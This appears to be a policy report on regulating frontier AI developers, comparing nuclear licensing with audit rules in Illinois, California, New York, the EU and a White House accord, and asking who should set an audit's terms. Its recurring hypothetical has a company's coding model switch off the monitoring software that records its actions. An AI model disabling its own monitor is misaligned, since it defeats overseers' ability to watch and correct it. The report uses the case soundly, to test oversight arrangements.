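Ritchie and colleagues want a UK regulator for frontier AI that, like the British nuclear regulator, sets broad duties and lets companies decide how to meet them. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give regulators, users and companies that build on their models the information they need.

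Nuclear regulators use safety cases to assess sites. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that safety cases could serve the same purpose for AI, whether companies adopt them voluntarily or governments require them. Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer that could not make a robust safety case for a worrying capability could neither develop nor deploy the system.

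Suppose a developer, Larkfield, writes a safety case for using its coding model internally. Larkfield claims that the model cannot do serious damage because monitoring software records everything it does and an engineer reviews any alarm within a day. As evidence, Larkfield attaches tests in which the monitor caught 98 of 100 staged attacks. The argument depends on the monitor always running. Once the model has switched the monitor off, the test results no longer support the claim, but an auditor would know this only by also reading the incident log.

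Belfield would have the company make a safety case before training begins, setting out the capabilities and risks it expects and how it will secure and test the model. This would be harder to write than a nuclear safety case. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core should behave before they load the fuel, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly. A safety case written before training would therefore have to rest largely on the company's precautions, such as when it will pause to test and what results would make it stop.

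The rest of Belfield's scheme starts from duties to inform the government, which could harden over time into stopping points.

| Stage | Early duty | Possible later duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Tell the government about a planned frontier training run | Submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for the regulator's approval |
| Security | Describe the protections against theft and tampering | Meet a set security standard, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest levels |
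| Data centres | Report large facilities and large foreign computing jobs | Give auditors anonymised usage reports, and admit inspectors who check the chips |
| Before release | Share the results of the company's own safety tests | Wait for a decision based on independent tests; the regulator can demand more tests or safeguards |

This gradual approach gives a regulator time to learn before it has to refuse anything. But it has no stopping point before internal deployment, which is where Larkfield's trouble started. The regulator could add one, but would have to define internal deployment narrowly enough that a researcher could still run a quick test.

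Stopping points also depend on a model being finished at some moment. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, expects this may change. In *What Should Be Done*, a late June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he describes future models that keep learning in use, changing weekly or hourly and differing between users. A regulator could not approve every version. It could require permission only for significant gains in capability, as ControlAI's application licence does, but someone would have to keep measuring capability to tell whether a gain was significant.

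### Review and audit

The AI proposals tie periodic review mainly to new information. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat a risk assessment when they learn something important about a model's capabilities after release. This suits AI because a new way of using an old model can suddenly make it more dangerous, but it depends on the developer to recognise the new information and act on it.

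Several of the proposals include independent audits, usually as a power the regulator should have. Anderljung and colleagues say that regulators may need authority to require audits against established safety frameworks. Belfield suggests that third-party auditors could assess the risks of a training run. Ball has a more developed plan, in which the government would license private auditors, who would check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Different auditors could specialise in cyber risks, biological risks, or how a company governs the use of AI to build better AI. ControlAI's proposal, the closest to a full licensing scheme, does not mention audits.

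There appears to be no published draft that rewrites the nuclear licence conditions for AI, and so no audit clause to report. The closest work is *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a set of notes from 2019 in which a policy professional applied lessons from British nuclear safety to AI. The notes were posted unedited in 2022, with a warning that they fell short of proper policy research. They recommend an expert regulator modelled on the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which would inspect random samples of projects and code, require permission only in specified extreme cases, and rarely use its legal powers. They contain no licence conditions or guidance on how a developer should settle the terms of a particular audit.

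ONR also regulates ordinary workplace safety at nuclear sites. The notes claim that this helps inspectors, because a site that is careless about small hazards may be careless about large ones. An AI auditor could reason in the same way from a developer's handling of minor incidents, but only if the audit's scope included them.

### A licence condition for audits

The condition below is an invented example. Its opening wording comes from the nuclear licence, its advance notice provision from the American offshore rules, and its last paragraph from the Millstone order.

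A licence condition adapted from hazardous-site licensing could require a developer to make and carry out adequate arrangements for independent audits of the safety and security of its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. At least 60 days before an audit is due, the developer would send the regulator proposed terms. These would set out the models, activities, records and period to be examined, the standard to be applied, the date of the next audit and the events that would bring it forward, and the auditor's name, qualifications and financial ties to the developer. The developer and the regulator would have to agree the terms in writing, and neither could change them alone. If they had not agreed 30 days before the audit was due, terms in a schedule to the licence would apply. The regulator could also order an additional audit after a safety incident. The auditor would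 send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

Paragraph 4 is there because deadlock over an audit helps the company. A developer that cannot agree terms goes without an audit and, unlike the owner of a reactor that is shut down, loses nothing by waiting. The schedule removes that advantage if its terms are strict. It might require an audit every six months, by a firm that the regulator picks, covering every control in the three groups that Gomez and colleagues use for internal audit: those on the model, on the system around it and on the company's governance.

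Now suppose Larkfield proposes its usual terms, under which Mercer checks the published documents every January and no event brings the next audit forward. The regulator also wants Mercer to read the incident logs, and to do an early audit whenever a model disables its monitor. Larkfield dislikes both demands but dislikes the schedule more, so it accepts them in return for keeping Mercer, which already knows its systems. When the coding model disables its monitor in March, an audit falls due, and Larkfield breaks its licence if it ignores the event.

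If paragraph 3 required Larkfield only to notify the regulator of its terms, and paragraph 4 were removed, Mercer would check the published documents in January as before. The regulator would at least know how narrow the audit was. It could order another audit under paragraph 5, but only if it heard about the incidents in March, and nothing in Larkfield's terms would make that likely.

If paragraph 3 required the regulator's approval, Larkfield would still draft the audit terms, and the regulator would accept or reject them. After the terms took effect, the regulator could withdraw its approval, as ONR can under the nuclear licence, and make Larkfield submit new ones. If the regulator had instead agreed the terms with Larkfield, it would be bound by them and would need Larkfield's consent to widen them.

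| Power in paragraph 3 | If the regulator does not respond | If the regulator later wants wider terms |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | Larkfield's terms stand | It can only direct an additional audit |
| Agreed | The schedule applies | It needs Larkfield's consent, or directs an additional audit |
| Approved | The schedule applies; without paragraph 4, no audit takes place | It withdraws its approval and Larkfield submits new terms |

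Anyone copying the word "agreed" from the nuclear licence could misread it, because an agreement under that licence relaxes a requirement that already binds the operator. A drafter could use the same meaning here by writing strict terms into the licence and letting the regulator agree to lighter ones. Larkfield would then have to justify every reduction. This version is simpler than the one above and probably stronger, but somebody would have to write strict terms that suit every developer.

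A single condition can also combine these powers. The regulator might require its approval for the audit's scope, because that is where a company gains most from narrow terms, but only require notification when the auditor replaces a team member.

### A model has no fence

Withdrawing an AI developer's licence would not recover stolen copies of its model. A nuclear regulator that shuts a reactor knows where it is, but a model is a file, and anyone who steals it can run it on suitable computers elsewhere.

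Belfield proposes regulating the physical equipment, since training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres. The supply of advanced chips is also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each item that the main nuclear export-control group monitors has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A government could therefore let only licensed developers accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

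Site licensing suits the training of AI models better than their use. Belfield concedes that the case for it would weaken considerably if developers learned to train models across many scattered sites or with far less computing power. A stolen model also needs no further training to be dangerous, so an AI licence would have to emphasise preventing theft over responding to it. Yet Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs, though not the most capable states. Security is therefore a central part of an audit's scope, because whoever steals a model can use it without meeting the licence's other conditions.

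### Licensing without published criteria

ONR can judge whether a reactor is safe enough because it can draw on decades of operating experience and published principles. Frontier AI has no comparable basis for judgment. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and warned that regulating too early could lock poor requirements into law.

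Ball's essay describes a case of licensing without criteria. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a testing programme for frontier models. The government called the programme voluntary, but Ball argued that it was a compulsory licensing scheme. The administration then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. According to Ball, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission, including the officials who would grant it. He expected the officials to keep refusing until they had a standard, and doubted that they could write a good one soon because so few of them had worked on frontier AI.

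Delay costs developers money because they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball also thinks delay is bad for safety, since developers learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use their models. That is a good way to learn how people get around a safeguard, but a terrible way to find out whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

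Ball had an interest in the outcome, since he was about to join OpenAI and was affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the kind of private auditor he recommends. His complaint is still strong, because a developer cannot comply with a rule that nobody has written, and an auditor cannot check compliance with it. The complaint does not depend on thinking the risks are small, and he calls the government's safety concerns legitimate.

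His remedy is to start from the safety frameworks developers have already published and let auditors and governments improve them. He accepts the criticism that companies would be grading themselves against their own promises, but replies that nobody else can yet write better ones. This is a reasonable starting point, though it would not help with a company that promised very little.

The regulator that Ritchie and colleagues propose could have the same problem. "Intolerable risk" is no clearer than an unpublished standard until the regulator explains what it will tolerate. ONR's conditions are just as broad, but ONR publishes the principles it uses to assess safety cases. An AI regulator would need to publish its own principles before it refused its first licence.

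### The comparison with medicines

*Certified Safe* (2024) finds approval regulation, in which a company needs the government's permission before it can proceed, particularly promising for frontier AI. The familiar example is medicines, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the comparison holds. A drug takes years to develop by a process that hardly changes, and little that the manufacturer does after shipping it can make it more dangerous. An AI system can become unsafe after release if users find a way around its safeguards, or if somebody hid malicious material in its training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a bank is a better comparison, since a failure in its procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

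This is a good argument against approving a model only once. It is weaker against a licence like the nuclear one, which binds the holder for as long as it operates. Anderljung and colleagues' deployment licence also lasts only while the developer meets the standards. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about banks, though, periodic audits matter more for AI than for medicines, because the evidence behind an approval goes out of date faster.

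### Who would have the expertise

A regulator that understands less than the companies may rely on them to tell it what is safe. Anderljung and colleagues suggest protections against this, including independent experts and a waiting period before officials can work for the companies they regulated. But officials still need to know enough to recognise a bad safety case.

ControlAI wants to make AISI the regulator in Britain because AISI has much of the government's technical knowledge. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, opposes this. It argues that AISI works well because developers trust it as an independent technical body, and that they would cooperate less with an institute that could punish them. It recommends giving AISI a legal footing and independence from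 ministers, but no regulatory powers. AISI would develop tests and support third-party assessments. The paper accepts that frontier AI may eventually need a new regulator.

A legal right to see models and records would weaken this objection but not remove it. AISI would no longer depend on goodwill for access, but company staff may still tell a friendly researcher about a worrying result long before they would report it to a regulator, and such early warnings are worth protecting. Ritchie and colleagues think the best option might be to create a separate regulator and let AISI advise it, much as the National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise within government. The drawback is that two public bodies would compete for the same few specialists.

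Ball would rely on private auditors instead, because they can pay higher salaries and buy computing power quickly. This helps with testing, but the regulator would still have to judge whether an audit's scope was wide enough and whether its auditor was competent. The drafted condition would fail if the official reading Larkfield's proposal did not know that incident logs existed.

Britain also has limited leverage. Ritchie and colleagues warn that developers might leave the UK rather than accept requirements they do not already meet elsewhere, and recommend building on international commitments that companies have made. Ritchie returns to this idea in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which calls for compulsory testing before release. Most frontier developers agreed to such testing under voluntary principles signed in Seoul, so making it compulsory would add little to what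 they have promised.

### Whether licences protect the largest companies

A large developer can afford lawyers, safety teams and auditors more easily than a new competitor. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety* notes that big companies may even welcome regulation for this reason. Anderljung and colleagues agree that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies for smaller organisations that need a development licence.

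High thresholds deal with most of the problem. A start-up that spends $20 million a year would fall far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, and Belfield argues that compliance would be a small part of the cost for companies that can afford frontier training. But a challenger that reached the threshold would face its first safety case, audit and negotiation with the regulator all at once, against rivals that had been through the process several times and had helped shape what the regulator considered normal. Larkfield, for example, could tell its regulator that Mercer's narrow audit was standard industry practice, which might be true if Larkfield had gone through the process first.

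## What do current AI laws and agreements require?

No American or European law on frontier AI requires a regulator to agree an audit's terms with the developer before the audit starts. Illinois requires a yearly audit, but the developer hires the auditor and decides the plan. California has set rules for auditors but does not require anyone to use one, and New York removed its audit requirement before it took effect. The EU can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. Any other commitments are only promises, several of which companies made in September 2026.

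### Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The sponsor had filed the first of four floor amendments only on May 11, and that speed may explain some unresolved points in the text.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay gives developers time to fit Illinois compliance into what they may already do for California and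 New York.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains most of the developer's safety duties. The main duty is to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company manages catastrophic risk. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protection of unreleased models from theft, the response to safety incidents, and the risks of models used inside the company. Section 10 also requires a transparency report with each new model and bans false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor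 must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make them work.

The Act sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects. A developer can address biological weapons by promising a single test of whether its model helps with them, or by promising twenty tests and an outside review. In either case, the auditor can truthfully report that the company kept its promise. When assessing internal controls, an auditor has some room to call a promise inadequate, but the Act does not require that judgment.

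The audit Illinois requires does not directly cover incident reporting, because the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15. An auditor can still review incident records, since the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Yet under another section, a developer can comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of incident reporting, which goes further than Illinois's own audit requirement.

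The developer must hire an auditor every year. The Act does not set the month, the past period the audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it, and no incident triggers an extra audit.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though the Act does not name any. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not require a waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer, or limit how many years the same firm can audit that developer.

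The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols, such as making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises or restricting notes and copies. These restrictions are understandable for documents that describe how to defeat a safeguard, but a developer could also use them to slow down an auditor it thought was probing too deeply. Nobody is responsible for settling disputes over what is reasonably necessary.

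Two public bodies receive information under the Act: the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Neither approves the auditor or the audit plan, and the developer does not have to tell them whom it has hired before it sends them the report. The Act's closest provision to an agreed schedule covers risk summaries rather than audits. Developers must send the emergency agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing, with updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". It is unclear whether the agency agrees the schedule or only the updates.

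From January 1, 2027, the Act also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles a licence, but the agency cannot refuse the statement because a model is dangerous, or attach audit terms to it.

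The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and state the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It must also name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Readers can learn from these details how narrow an audit was, which they could not learn from Mercer's headline of "full compliance".

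In Illinois, the developer sees the audit report first. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the agency. At Millstone, by contrast, the outside team had to report to the company and the regulator at the same time. The Illinois developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The Attorney General and the agency can ask for access to the report, but again with redactions. The Act does not expressly give them a right to obtain an unredacted report, though it exempts any they hold from freedom of information requests.

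A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade a developer to have an audit. Failing to follow the framework carries the same penalties, and an auditor's finding could lead to such a case. The penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a careless report faces none under that section.

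Suppose Larkfield qualifies and hires Mercer again in January 2028. This time Mercer would have to go beyond published documents, assess internal controls and check whether Larkfield follows its framework for models used internally. It would have good grounds to ask for the incident log. If the coding model then switched off its monitor in March, Larkfield would have to report this within 72 hours only if the model had used deceptive techniques against the company in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that openly disabled slow software to finish a job might meet neither test. Mercer could then be the first outsider to read about the incident, ten months later.

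### California

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality for them, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any requirement to hire an auditor in order to develop or run an AI system in the state. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation.

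The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It has no deadline for designating the first IVO, so developers may not be able to hire one until well after that date.

The developer and the independent verification organization (IVO) agree on scope and frequency between themselves. The agency has its say earlier, when an organization applies to be designated as an IVO and must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency could reject an applicant with weak methods, but it would have no say if a designated IVO later agreed to leave a client's incident logs out of an assessment.

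When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. An IVO can charge market rates to the companies it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the outcome. Grounds for removal include misleading reports, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that raises reasonable doubts about the IVO's integrity or competence. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

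SB 813 does not require anyone to publish an assessment. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. A developer faces no penalty for not using an IVO, but using one may help it in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, where the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

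Earlier drafts of the law went further. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version that included a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and a category of assessment under an "advanced safety standard", separate from checks on compliance with state law. The enacted law has neither. Some summaries still describe an earlier draft, including the one GovBuddy prints above the enacted text.

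AB 1405 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit after January 1, 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an outside check of the controls a developer uses to follow its framework would probably count as a covered audit. A laboratory test of whether a model can help with a pathogen probably would not, because it measures the model rather than the company's controls.

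Registration is much easier than designation. An auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The agency does not have to test the auditor's competence. It issues a registration number and publishes a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The duties after registration are more demanding. The auditor must give the client a report that states the audit's scope and results, any material gaps in the evidence or access, and anything within the scope that it did not assess. It must keep its evidence for at least ten years. It may not audit a system that it materially helped to design or run, or take a client if their relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the matter under audit in the previous 12 months.

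An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from AB 1405's independence rules if they follow those of their profession, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

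The agency does not approve audit plans. It may investigate reports of misconduct, which anyone can submit through its website, and may remove an auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to correct the problem. It can also refer a case to the Attorney General. The law sets no fine of its own. The auditor's report goes to the client, and the law does not require it to be sent to the state or published.

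### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require an audit, although published accounts disagree. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among large developers' duties under the act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act required large developers to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit and to publish a redacted report, but that the amended law dropped this requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also finds no audit requirement in the final version.

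The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, supports Cooley's account. It repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. The new article has ten sections, including ones on transparency, reporting, developer disclosure and rulemaking, but none of the section headings mentions an audit. The accounts that describe an audit duty appear to be based on the earlier text.

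The final law requires large developers to disclose the role of third-party evaluators but not to use them. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer chooses the evaluators and decides what they examine and when.

The amendment also weakened the law by removing a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for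 Frontier AI Models*).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require the provider to hire an outsider to check any of this.

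The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides for outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company does not need independent evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model already on the market. It is also exempt if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but offering poor pay or an impossible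 timetable makes it easier to meet.

The evaluation accompanies the company's risk assessments, so its timing depends on new models and important changes rather than a fixed schedule. The company picks the evaluator and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it used no evaluator, it has to justify that too. The full report stays confidential, and the company publishes a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. These are evaluations of models, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, so an evaluator could do one well without learning whether the company follows its own incident procedures.

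Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, a power that no American state has. It can do so when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model, including its source code. Because the regulator decides what to examine, when, and who does it, the procedure is closer to an inspection than to an audit that the company pays for. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its testing and safeguards, but the company cannot veto the terms of the evaluation.

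Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds for a fine. If Larkfield had a turnover of $2 billion, a fine could reach about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first missed audit in Illinois. But Article 92 sets no minimum frequency, so the Commission could legally go years without examining a company.

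### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

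Under the White House AI accord, each company agrees to have four layers of checks: technical controls, an internal team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop a model from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways.

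This scope is better than it first looks, because an auditor who took it seriously would ask for the records of Larkfield's disabled monitor. A monitor that a model can switch off is not operating as intended. But the company decides what it intended, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let the company hire a firm to test one model and never look at how managers handled the results.

The accord does not set an audit frequency, and the only qualification it requires of the outsider is independence. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies are to meet to establish standards and best practices. The outsider reports to the board committee. Neither a regulator nor the public has a right to the report, and a company that ignores the accord breaks no law.

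On October 4, 2026, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Crowell & Moring, the force will coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which is the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The firm does not mention approving auditors or their plans among the force's tasks.

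The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops. As of December 2026, it remains a voluntary commitment.

### Embedded evaluators

Two of the signatories had already promised more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers accept embedded third-party evaluators, who work within the company instead of visiting once a year. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI, which he heads, would match the commitment.

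An embedded evaluator could have seen Larkfield's monitor go off in March and might have asked why nobody was investigating. That depends on which systems the evaluator can see and whom it may tell, and both pledges leave those decisions to the developer. As of December 2026, there is still no statute requiring either company to keep its pledge, and either can change the evaluator or end the arrangement without a regulator's consent.

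### Federal proposals and pre-emption

A federal law could replace the state duties, because Congress can override state law on matters within its powers. Illinois has prepared for this by requiring its emergency agency to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that is substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the Illinois rules on incident reporting and independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal requirements instead. The White House accord would not qualify, because it is not binding and does not require incident reports to the government.

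This arrangement protects the audit only while Congress leaves Illinois free to decide what counts as equivalent. Congress could bar states from regulating frontier developers and replace the Illinois audit with a weaker one or none. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the Illinois duty stands unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or Illinois repeals it.

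Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment. Developers that failed to comply could face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department would run the programme and could arrange independent third-party assessments within it. The bill would give a regulator far more control over scope and timing than Illinois does, but because the programme is for testing, a developer could complete it without anyone auditing how the company is run.

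### Who sets each term

| Instrument | Fixed by the text | Left to the developer | Decided by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Compliance with Section 10 and internal controls; a yearly audit; basic competence and conflict rules | Content of the framework, timing within the year, period examined, choice of auditor | None of the audit terms |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | Matters to consider in designating IVOs; no fees that depend on results | Whether to have an assessment, and its scope, frequency and IVO | Which auditors become IVOs |
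| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Registration, independence rules and the contents of reports | Scope, frequency and choice of registered auditor, unless another law sets them | Removal from the register; any extra professional standards |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved; no audit | Whether to use outsiders, and on what terms | None of the audit terms |
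| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluation of systemic risks, with two exceptions; qualifications | Choice of evaluator, detailed scope and timetable | None in advance; the AI Office receives the company's explanation |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Grounds for an evaluation; criteria for experts | None of the terms | Scope, timing and choice of experts |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside assessment of controls, monitoring and detection | Detailed scope, frequency and choice of auditor or evaluator | None of the terms |
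| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | A public promise to accept them | Access, duration and choice of evaluator | None of the terms |

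## Who should have the authority to agree an audit's terms?

A regulator should have the final say on what an audit of a frontier developer covers, and can usually let the developer propose who carries it out. Two arrangements outside AI support this division. British financial regulators set the scope of outside reviews themselves and usually let the company hire the reviewer. The US Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, kept a veto over Facebook's privacy assessor but let the company write the criteria. The assessor approved Facebook's privacy controls for a period when a political consulting firm was harvesting its users' data.

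### Five ways to allocate the decision

The table compares five allocations. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statute fixes the terms | No negotiation before each audit, but corrections wait for the legislature | Whatever lawmakers knew when they voted | The terms are public, and so are the votes | Companies lobby hard once, before the bill passes |
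| The developer decides | Fastest | The developer's own, which is the deepest | Almost none outside the company | There is no regulator to capture, so the pressure falls on the auditor |
| The developer proposes and the regulator may object | Fast, because silence lets the audit start | The developer drafts, and officials have to notice what is missing | Blurred, because the regulator can say it never agreed | An official can help a company by doing nothing |
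| The regulator must approve | Slow if the regulator lacks staff | Both sides contribute | The regulator answers for the terms it approved | An official has to sign a weak scope, which leaves a record |
| The regulator appoints the auditor and sets the terms | Slow without a list of vetted auditors | Depends on how well officials know the company | Clearest | Lowest for the developer, but the auditor may avoid findings that embarrass the regulator |

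A legislature can decide separately who sets each term of an audit. Illinois, for example, fixed the frequency by statute but let the developer choose the auditor. Who decides matters most for scope, because a company has the most to gain from narrowing it.

### Skilled person reviews in Britain

Section 166 of Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets two financial regulators order a report on a company from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person. The expert may be an accountant, a lawyer, an actuary or a technologist. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial companies behave towards customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

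The FCA can tell a company to hire an expert or appoint one itself. If the company does the hiring, the FCA must nominate or approve the expert, and it may give the company a shortlist. Under either route, the FCA sets the scope and the company pays, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*.

The company can comment on the terms but cannot veto them. In *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, the handbook chapter on these reviews, the FCA says it will normally talk to the company before deciding. They can discuss the scope, the likely cost, who should do the work and whether there is a better way to get the information. The FCA then sets out the purpose, scope and timetable in a written notice.

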